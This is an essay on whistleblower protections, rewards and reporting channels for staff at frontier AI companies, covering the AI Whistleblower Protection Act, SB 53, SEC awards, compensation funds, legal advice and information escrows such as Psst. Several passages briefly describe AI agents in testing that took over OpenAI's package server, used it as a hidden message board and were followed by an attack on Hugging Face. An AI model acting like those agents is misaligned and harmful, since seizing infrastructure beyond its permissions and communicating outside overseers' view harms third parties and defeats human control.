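The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the biggest gaps in California's SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) introduced a companion bill in the House. The Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes it as better than SB 53 because it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures.

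The bill protects a person who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Bullock and Arnold, it also covers security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or others steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Some of the OpenAI staff who complained about lax security might have qualified on that ground. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe.

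Reports may go to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that after 180 days she could take the case to a federal court and a jury. She could win her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court.

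#### Proposed changes

Gitau and colleagues, who work at AIWI and a research group called CARMA, support the bill but want to amend it. Their best criticism is of the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the bill doesn't define an adequate response. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI patched its package server after agents took it over, and then resumed the hacking tests. An engineer who lost her job after reporting this would have faced an argument over whether the patch was an "appropriate" response before a court considered why she lost it. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase. A company that had dealt with a danger properly could still show that in answer to the report.

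The bill also covers only federal violations, although states have written most of the law on frontier AI. It would cover a breach of SB 53's framework rule only if the breach also broke federal law or involved a sufficiently serious danger. An employee in California could rely on section 1102.5 instead, but a colleague at the same company's office in another state might have no comparable protection. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect reports to state regulators and attorneys general.

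The bill also wouldn't cover staff at independent evaluators, who aren't the AI company's employees or contractors. Their employer may test a model under an unpaid agreement with the company, and they could discover that the company had reported only its best results. The proposed amendment would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, suggests that such gaps matter. Over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under it failed, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

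The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, doubling the back pay would roughly replace a year's lost income, but not unvested shares granted in earlier years, which may have multiplied in value since. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts toward back pay, so the amendment would explicitly include it.

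The proposed amendment would also protect employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country along with their job. Winning a lawsuit two years later is little help to someone who has already had to leave. Under the amendment, an employee who showed credible evidence of retaliation could stay and work for up to two years at a time while the complaint was pending. Other changes would ban contracts that could discourage reports, protect people who help a whistleblower or refuse an illegal order, and allow courts to intervene early.

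The proposed punishments are more debatable. A company could have to pay up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or $200 million on revenue of $20 billion. Managers who retaliated deliberately could go to prison, for up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues rightly argue that a payout of $600,000 means nothing to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But the threat of prison could also make managers afraid to dismiss someone who deserved it. The penalties would probably also make the bill harder to pass, since part of its appeal has been that it requires so little of companies.

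The most ambitious amendment would protect whistleblowers who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when danger is imminent. It resembles the EU's rule, but Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unprecedented in the United States. It would exclude classified information, and trade secrets would need similar care because public disclosure can't be undone.

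#### Where the bill stands

In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. But in 2026 an unofficial tracker, Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill's introduction as its latest step.

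In June 2026 two of its supporters, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment has no effect unless the final text includes it. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

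### Four people and three reports

Suppose four people learn the same things about a large frontier AI company: a researcher who assesses catastrophic risks, an ordinary software engineer, a contractor, and someone who left the company last year. Each could tell the authorities, or a non-profit evaluator such as METR, that the company has broken its published safety framework or that it is doing something lawful but dangerous.

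| Who reports | Breach of the framework, to the authorities | Lawful danger, to the authorities | Either one, to a non-profit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk researcher in California | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by SB 53 if the danger is catastrophic | Not protected |
| Ordinary engineer in California | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractor in California | Possibly protected by section 1102.5 if a staffing firm employs her; not if she is self-employed | Not protected | Not protected |
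| Former employee in California | Unclear | Unclear for a former risk researcher; otherwise not protected | Not protected |
| Any of the four, working in the EU | Protected by the Directive if the conduct also breaches the AI Act | Protected only if the practice defeats the purpose of EU rules | Usually not protected |
| Any of the four, if the federal bill passes | Protected if the breach also violates federal law, or if it meets the bill's test for dangers | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately | Not protected |

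It is uncertain whether California's sections protect a former employee who makes a report after leaving, because they refer to an "employee" and don't specify what happens in that case. Section 1102.5 does forbid a new employer from punishing her for a report she made in an old job. Her old employer can no longer dismiss her, but it can threaten to sue her or keep her out of a share sale, and the wording leaves unclear whether she could stop it.

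The last column is almost empty because evaluators are not government bodies. In the EU, a private conversation with METR does not count as a report to an authority or a public disclosure, although a company may appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. An employee who needs an evaluator's help to understand a technical danger therefore has to choose between telling the evaluator, who is most likely to understand her, and telling someone else with legal protection.

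As a partial exception, Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee because the company believes she may report a violation to the government. If a company catches an engineer telling an evaluator about a violation of its framework, and fires her because it fears she will call the Attorney General next, she has a claim. She would have to show that the company fired her because of that fear, not because of the conversation itself.

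### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Companies seldom write down that they dismissed someone for making a report. Work Lawyers say that most cases depend on circumstantial evidence, of which timing is often the most telling. The company holds most of the other evidence, such as managers' messages and records of how it treated other people accused of the same thing.

California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 both make the employee's task easier than it is in most lawsuits. She has to show that her report was probably a factor in the company's action against her, even if there were others. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the report played some part, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. If each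 side only had to show that its case was more likely than not, the company would win. Under California's rule the employee wins, because 60% falls well short of clear and convincing.

Since 2024 California has also presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity. Equal Rights Advocates say that the Labor Commissioner previously couldn't pursue many claims because workers struggled to show an employer's motive. The presumption should cover a researcher who reports a violation, but it may not cover one who reports only a danger that breaks no law. It is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which, as the legislature wrote it in 2023, refers to the chapter containing section 1102.5, while SB 53's protections are in a newer, separate chapter.

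Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees. Someone who raises a concern every month will have raised one within 90 days of any dismissal, whatever the reason for it. A presumption of retaliation based on dates will therefore sometimes protect people whom employers had good cause to dismiss. An employee who expects to lose her job could also make a report to gain protection. This is a reason to let employers rebut the presumption, as California does.

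#### The OpenAI executive

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against him.

California law makes such retaliation a little easier to prove than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they call it almost impossible. She wouldn't have to show that OpenAI's reason was invented, but she would first have to show that she had made a protected report. Telling a manager that a product would break a law protecting children could qualify, but arguing that the product is a bad idea doesn't. A court would then consider when the man complained, whether the people who dismissed her knew about her objections,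 and what OpenAI had done in similar cases. Nearly all of that evidence is inside the company.

OpenAI's position is also reasonable, if the facts support it. A company has to deal with a discrimination complaint even if the accused person has been raising safety concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, if the complaint was genuine but OpenAI responded more harshly because she had become inconvenient. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

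#### The xAI engineer

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his allegation that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok.

The content of his warnings could matter as much as xAI's motive. Section 1102.5 would protect a warning that biased answers were breaking an anti-discrimination law, if he had reasonable cause to believe it, but not a general view that Grok was unsafe or unfair. SB 53 would protect him only if he was a covered employee and had reported either a breach of the Act or a catastrophic danger, which ordinary bias is not. So even if his warnings annoyed his managers, xAI could win by showing that he had criticised the product without reporting anything the law covers.

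Evidence that an engineer was dismissed after repeatedly warning about risks could help either side in court. Managers may have got tired of hearing the warnings. The engineer may also have kept reopening decisions his colleagues had already made, or the company may have had an unrelated complaint about his work. Dated emails that name a specific problem and the law it may break would help a court decide between these explanations, but engineers who are worried about a model don't usually write that way unless a lawyer has told them to.

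A whistleblower who loses in court may have to pay their own legal fees. Work Lawyers cite a 2025 California appeal ruling in which the employer proved that it would have made the same decision anyway, and the court held that the employee could not recover her legal fees, even though her report had played a part. A company looking for a legitimate reason to act against an engineer will start with records such as a missed deadline or an angry email, which many good engineers have on file.

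## Rewards and a public whistleblower office

Laws against retaliation can at best put an employee back where she was before she reported a problem. A reward programme pays her for the information, so she may end up better off than if she had kept quiet. The SEC, which received the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts, runs the best-known US programme. AI company staff can already use it, but only if their information points to a violation of securities law. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a reward.

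### How the SEC programme works

Suppose an AI company tells its investors that outside experts have tested its latest model for hacking ability, and an engineer knows they haven't. She sends the SEC a tip. To qualify for an award, she has to provide information from her own knowledge or analysis before the SEC asks her about the subject. SEC staff screen the tip and decide whether to investigate. If they do, she might spend months helping them, for example by explaining technical documents or telling them which records to subpoena.

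If the case ends in penalties of more than $1 million, she can apply for an award of 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. If the penalty were $40 million and the company paid $30 million of it, she would get between $3 million and $9 million. She would get nothing if the company didn't pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time but received no award, because the SEC had collected no money by the time it made its final order.

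The SEC normally pays the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing the whistleblower did counts against her. Otherwise, it can raise the percentage if she gave important information, kept helping or used the company's internal channel, and lower it if she waited too long to report, took part in the wrongdoing or undermined the internal channel. The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with the penalties it collects.

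Sorting the tips is a lot of work. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 48 people that year, or roughly one for every 560 tips, though most awards relate to tips from earlier years. Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, cite a 2023 estimate that the team sorting tips had only 30 to 50 employees. At that size, each employee would have 300 to 500 tips a year to sort, even without the ones from those two people.

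### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments*. In the first three months of fiscal 2026, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, the same outlet reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Payments then recovered, and the year's total reached 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

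The SEC's average whistleblower award was about $5.4 million in 2024, $1.3 million in 2025 and $2.4 million in 2026. The average varies a lot because a few large awards make up much of the total. In 2025, one group of whistleblowers shared about a fifth of all the money the SEC awarded.

The decline in enforcement is more worrying for future whistleblowers. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71%. In fiscal 2026, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in total and won orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). If whistleblowers had been behind every case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards of 30% would total about $330 million. Awards come from cases that the SEC has already won, so fewer cases now will probably mean less money for whistleblowers in a few years.

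The engineer's tip about the missing hacking test would go to the SEC, which says it cares about AI but has done little so far. Debevoise noted in March 2026 that the SEC had created a unit to pursue fraud involving AI and other new technologies, and that its examiners were checking what financial firms say about their use of AI. Yet under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC had charged only one AI-related fraud. The engineer might still benefit from reporting now, because the time limit for bringing securities fraud cases extends beyond the current administration.

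Other US agencies pay for tips. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, awarded more than $150 million to ten whistleblowers between July and September 2026, according to Newsroom America. It has also adopted a rule that presumes smaller awards will be set at 30%. Award decisions were taking more than two years on average when it proposed the change in June, according to a summary of the CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026).

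### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best figures on who exposes wrongdoing come from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) identified who revealed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%.

The numbers changed a little as the study developed. Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) reports that employees revealed 17% of 216 cases, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, financial analysts 13.8% and the SEC 6.6%.

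Employees were the largest single group, but more than four in five frauds came to light some other way. AI companies might well be different, because short sellers and analysts can study the accounts that listed companies must publish, whereas nobody outside a private AI company has comparable information about its safety tests. Employees would probably reveal a larger share of the problems that come to light, and more problems would probably stay hidden.

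Dyck and colleagues also studied the effect of financial rewards. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers. An employee can earn a reward for exposing fraud against the government, but not for most frauds against shareholders. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards affected who detected fraud where they were available, and that frivolous lawsuits did not increase. This is useful evidence, but companies that sell to the government may differ from others in ways that also make fraud easier to detect.

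According to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College indicates that reward schemes can also help deter fraud. Lee studied companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act and companies subject to the SEC programme.

People in experiments also report wrongdoing more often when they can earn a reward, according to a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. But they don't risk their careers by reporting. Overall, the evidence that rewards work against fraud is fairly good, though we have to guess how well they would work for reports about dangerous AI.

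### Thirty whistleblowers

In a March 2026 study, Beri and Baker looked at whistleblowers themselves. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project (a US group that supports whistleblowers) and one from Wikipedia. They considered only cases since 1970, and the sampled cases date from 1978 to 2020.

The cases span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). Fraud made up 23% of the wrongdoing and safety violations 20%. About three-quarters of the cases were American, and most involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, which is more than most frontier AI companies have.

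For each case, Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, and how and why the person reported it. They left a field blank when the sources were unclear, so many of their results are ranges. The low end is the result if none of the unclear cases had the feature in question, and the high end is the result if all of them did.

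| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
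| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |

At least nine in ten of the whistleblowers were insiders, and most of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many feared retaliation.

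#### What known cases cannot show

A list of famous whistleblowers leaves out everyone who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. Without those people, the cases can't show whether protection or money makes anyone more likely to report. For example, the 27% with a financial motive probably leaves out most people who would have reported only for money, because they mostly had no money on offer and so stayed silent. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used an official process that could have paid them.

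Choosing famous cases biases the other figures as well. Some cases may have become famous because the employer retaliated, in which case the true rate of retaliation is lower. People who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so the true rate of anonymity is probably higher. The sample also contains only people whose reports had some effect, and it is small. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, four who sought anonymity would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%.

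#### The ten recommendations

Beri and Baker define a whistleblower programme as a central office, covering a whole industry, that receives and investigates tips and gives people a reason to send them. They make ten recommendations for one in AI:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty, as the SEC and CFTC do.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
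3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory staff training.
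9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for instance with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service that helps people cope with the process and work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

The cases support some of these much better than others. Retaliation was common enough to justify the third, and widespread doubt that anyone would act supports the seventh and ninth. The first two rest on economic theory and the SEC's record, because so few people in the sample could have earned a reward. Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies, which supports the fourth even though it may sound excessive for software engineers.

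### What a reward would be worth to an AI engineer

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California paid whistleblowers the SEC's percentages, an engineer whose report led to the maximum penalty would get between $100,000 and $300,000. The SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so California would also need a lower threshold. An award of $300,000 is about six and a half months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, based on the self-reported salaries that Gitau and colleagues collected.

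She could also lose equity by reporting. Suppose she has $2 million vested and thinks there is a 20% chance that her report will lead to a penalty, which is optimistic given how few SEC tips lead to awards. The last column below shows the added risk of losing all her equity at which her expected loss would equal her expected reward.

| Penalty | Her share | Award if she succeeds | Expected award | Added risk of losing $2 million that cancels it out |
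|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | 1 percentage point |
| $1 million | 30% | $300,000 | $60,000 | 3 percentage points |
| $10 million | 30% | $3 million | $600,000 | 30 percentage points |

With SB 53's penalties, even a small risk of losing her equity outweighs the reward. If she thought the risk was 25%, the penalty would have to be about $8.3 million before a 30% share covered her expected loss, or $25 million before a 10% share did. She might also lose her salary, and most people would want extra compensation for taking the risk.

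Raising the percentage can't close this gap. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% unless penalties are large enough, because they may give up very lucrative careers. As an extreme example of AI pay, they cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. But they also explain that the reward has to stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, pay the penalty, collect the reward and split the difference. With a $1 million cap, even a 90% share would be less than half of the engineer's equity.

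A small reward could still matter to someone who already wants to report. An extra $60,000 in expected income won't persuade a frightened engineer, but a less frightened one might see it as a way to pay rent while she looks for another job.

### Larger penalties, fixed awards and a compensation fund

Larger penalties would increase the rewards and make violations less profitable. If a company gains $50 million by skipping a safety test and has a one in five chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $250 million for skipping the test to lose money on average. Companies would fight such a law, and Beri and Baker warn that introducing very large penalties and rewards all at once could make companies resist other regulation too, such as audits. They suggest a gradual approach.

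However, if whistleblowers are paid 30% of the penalty, an engineer who reports a company for running a dangerous but legal test would get nothing, because there would be no penalty.

A fixed award could cover her. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges in certain kinds of fraud, mostly against government programmes. The programme pays when prosecutors bring charges, which can be years before a case ends, and the whistleblower can still get a larger reward later. The department argues that people will report sooner if they know roughly how much they will get and when.

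An AI office could use the same idea without waiting for charges, by paying once its engineers confirmed that a reported danger was real and serious. The rewards would need to be much larger, since $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. With no court case to settle which dangers are serious enough, the office would also need published criteria and a way to appeal.

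A compensation fund would cover a whistleblower's losses. If the company dismissed her or cancelled her equity after a report, the fund would replace her income and perhaps some of the equity while she went to court, and she would repay the fund if she won. Paying ten people a year $2 million each would cost $20 million a year, which large AI companies could easily cover through a levy. SB 53's penalties could not reliably finance the fund, because it would need the most money before whistleblowers' reports had led to any penalties.

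The main difficulty would be deciding whom to pay. A fund that waited for proof of retaliation would pay too late, but one that paid everybody who reported a concern before losing their job would attract people who expected to lose it anyway. One compromise would be to pay living costs and legal fees quickly on modest evidence, and delay compensation for equity until a court or independent panel had heard both sides. The delay would also allow more time to value private shares.

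For AI, a compensation fund plus fixed awards looks better than copying the SEC's whistleblower program. It deals directly with the engineer's biggest financial risk and can cover dangers that don't involve breaking a law. Adding a percentage reward would be useful if legislators raised the penalties.

### Objections to paying whistleblowers

Atkins has said that the SEC's own programme creates "perverse incentives", according to *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026). The article, published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, strongly criticises how he has run the agency. Critics of rewards have four main worries.

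Critics of rewards worry first about weak tips, because sending a tip is easy and the chance of winning millions encourages people to guess. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025 and barred five from the programme, which it can do when someone makes three or more frivolous award claims. Beri and Baker reply that false tips undermine compliance only if they succeed, because a company that expects to pay penalties whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it.

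That is true, but false tips also take up investigators' time. Two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Checking a claim that a model can help build a weapon could take experts weeks, so bad tips would burden an AI office more than an agency that mostly reviews financial accounts. The office should be able to limit how many tips one person can send.

Delay is a more serious problem in AI. An employee who will earn a share of the penalty can increase her reward by letting the violation grow before she reports it. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so waiting until a company had broken its safety framework three times could triple her reward. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay, and Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026) describes similar reductions in this year's orders. Competition between colleagues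 also discourages delay, since the SEC may already have the information by the time an employee reports it. A fixed award gives an employee no reason to wait for the violation to grow.

Competition can also make people skip the internal channel, even when the company could fix the problem fastest. Debevoise points to this risk in another Justice Department programme, from 2024, which rewards only information that the department doesn't already have. Under the same programme, a company can usually avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets other conditions, even if the whistleblower reported to the department first. This sensibly encourages companies to come forward, but 120 days is too long when a company may replace its model in that time. An AI office could let an employee report internally first and keep her place in the queue for a week or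 two.

The last worry is that money might displace moral motives. An engineer who would have reported out of conscience may dislike looking as if she did it for a payout, and her colleagues may trust her less. Beri and Baker report that Wallmeier found conflicting results in the experiments on this. They also cite a 2010 study of 26 whistleblowers who reported fraud by drug companies and could claim 15% to 25% of the money recovered. The top three motives they reported were still integrity, justice and altruism. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way, so this is weak evidence that money didn't matter, but it suggests that rewards and conscience can coexist. Compensation for actual losses should cause less trouble than a reward, and nobody has to claim either.

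### Designing the office

An AI whistleblower office could be much smaller than the SEC's. If the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and 2% of them reported something each year, the office would get 100 tips. Ten investigators could each take ten tips a year and spend about five weeks on each one. Once the office accepted tips from the public, though, the few useful ones might get lost among thousands of others. It could keep a separate queue for AI company staff, and an employee who wanted to stay anonymous could have a lawyer confirm where she works.

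The office would have to move much faster than the SEC. A tip about OpenAI's package server on 5 July 2026 would have given it six days to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The CFTC's whistleblowers have waited years just for a decision on their awards. Somebody at the office should read each staff tip the same day and be able to call the company or an authority that can stop a test. That person would have to understand how AI companies run tests, and the government would compete for such people with companies that pay engineers more than half a million dollars a year.

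The office might also need to help people outside the United States. Beri and Baker want it to cover violations of export controls, such as smuggling AI chips into China, which people in Taiwan or elsewhere may be the first to notice. They suggest offering these witnesses S visas, which are for people who help law enforcement.

The office would also have to earn the trust of AI staff, many of whom have watched companies ignore warnings. Endorsements from industry leaders, which Beri and Baker suggest, could backfire if those leaders run the companies that staff want to report. The office would be more convincing if it published how many tips it received from staff, how quickly it answered them and how many led to an investigation, a penalty or a payment.

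## Lawyers, advisers and information escrows

There is no whistleblower office for AI, but lawyers and a few nonprofits help employees who are deciding whether to report something. Their services can protect an employee's identity, legal position or income, though rarely all three.

Suppose an engineer on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 was uneasy about it, but wasn't sure it mattered and didn't want to report it to anyone yet.

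### Legal advice

Her best first step would have been to see her own lawyer, before raising the matter with her manager. Legal privilege generally means a court can't force her or the lawyer to reveal what she says when she asks for advice. But it covers only the conversation. OpenAI could still question her under oath about what she saw, and its logs would still show which files she had opened.

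The lawyer would read the agreements she had signed, work out whether the law protects the disclosure she is considering, and tell her which records she may safely keep. If she decided to go to an agency, the lawyer could often approach it without giving her name. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide to paying for such help, adds that a lawyer can consult technical experts under the same privilege. She would need those experts because few employment lawyers could tell whether it is dangerous for AI agents to leave each other notes on a package server.

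Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to the guide. Lawyers often take a case for a share of the winnings if the client may earn a government reward. An engineer worried about a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law can't earn such a reward, so she needs savings or a lawyer who works for free.

### AIWI's referrals and anonymous questions

AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists seven organisations that support whistleblowers, with the countries they cover and their fees. Most charge nothing. Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, takes a small share of any SEC award. Google DeepMind's London staff could call Protect, a British charity with a free advice line. The line took 3,589 new cases from all industries in 2025 (Whistleblowing International Network, *Protect Publishes its Impact Report for 2025*, 2026).

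AIWI will help people choose among these groups, but it asks them not to describe their concern. Conversations with AIWI aren't privileged, so they could come out in a later lawsuit. The directory is also more like a referral from colleagues than an independent review, since one of the seven groups, Whistleblower Netzwerk, hosts AIWI, and Koch wrote his October opinion piece with a co-founder of another, Psst.

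AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a question service that AIWI runs for people who aren't sure they have seen anything wrong. The engineer would submit a question through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and receive a code for logging back in. AIWI stores no email address, so she would have to keep checking for replies. In an anonymous call, AIWI's staff would help her reword the question. They would then recruit independent experts, who must agree to keep the question confidential, and pass answers and follow-up questions between the experts and the engineer. AIWI deletes the exchange after 21 days without activity.

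The engineer's question must not contain confidential information or anything that identifies her or her employer. AIWI suggests imagining that a knowledgeable colleague will read it. She couldn't ask whether it is dangerous for agents to use a package server as a message board, because only a handful of people could have written that. She could ask what signs should make a company stop a test of AI agents, but she would get a more general answer and have to work out how it applied to her case. Her writing style could also identify her, so AIWI advises rewriting the question with a language model that runs on her own computer.

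Answers can take several weeks. About six weeks passed between the team's discovery and the attack on Hugging Face, so she might have heard back in time. An engineer who asked on 5 July, when agents took over the package server, probably wouldn't have.

AIWI says it has no ties to AI companies or governments. It does not say how many people have used the directory or the question service. Its only worked example is a fictional one about a man named Tom at "Omega AI Labs".

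### The theory of information escrow

An employee can be sure about a danger and still not want to be the only person who reports it. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a remedy, mainly for victims of sexual harassment. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, which forwards it only if a set number of other people complain about the same person. She doesn't know whether anyone has complained before her, but she knows her complaint won't be forwarded alone.

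The secrecy also makes the complaints more believable. When a second accuser comes forward after a public accusation, investigators have to consider whether she is copying the first. Accusers who use an escrow can't see each other's complaints, so they can't copy them unless they collude.

Suppose 30 people at an AI company know about a problem and none of them would report it alone. Each is 5% likely to deposit a report in an escrow that releases reports once it has two. The chance of no deposits is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and the chance of exactly one is 30 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁹, or about 34%. The chance of at least two is therefore about 45%, compared with no chance of a report without the escrow.

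| People who know | Chance that each deposits | Exactly one deposit | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 33% | 12% | 2% |
| 30 | 5% | 34% | 45% | 19% |
| 30 | 10% | 14% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |

The third column shows what Ayres and Unkovic call "orphaned" deposits, which are reports that nobody will ever act on.

An escrow can also make a report less likely. If each of the 30 people is 2% likely to report directly, the chance of at least one report is about 45%. If the same people use the escrow instead and nobody else joins them, the chance that it releases anything is 12%. The escrow has to raise each person's willingness from 2% to about 5% to match the 45% chance from direct reporting, although two matching reports are worth more than one. This is why Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors report directly at any time.

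They expect escrows to work best where people report too little and several people know about the wrongdoing. People at AI companies probably do report too little, but too few know about the wrongdoing if a company tells only five people, as the last row shows. The figures are also calculated as if people decide independently, so a fear shared by the whole staff would make a match much less likely.

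The best-known escrow is Callisto, which lets students record a sexual assault and releases the report only if someone else names the same attacker. By 2018 it covered 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, according to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018). Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. People who look up a reporting site are probably more inclined to report anyway, so the fivefold difference likely exaggerates Callisto's effect.

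### Psst

Psst, a nonprofit founded in September 2024, adapted the idea for staff in technology and government. Its online deposit box, the Safe, opened in January 2025. As TIME described it at the launch, a user picks her industry, employer and type of concern from menus and writes an account, which the site encrypts. She can ask to speak to one of Psst's lawyers straight away, anonymously if she likes, or tell them to do nothing unless another person submits a similar concern. The lawyers look for matches themselves, and if both people consent, Psst puts them in touch. The pair can then decide whether to approach a regulator, a journalist or a court.

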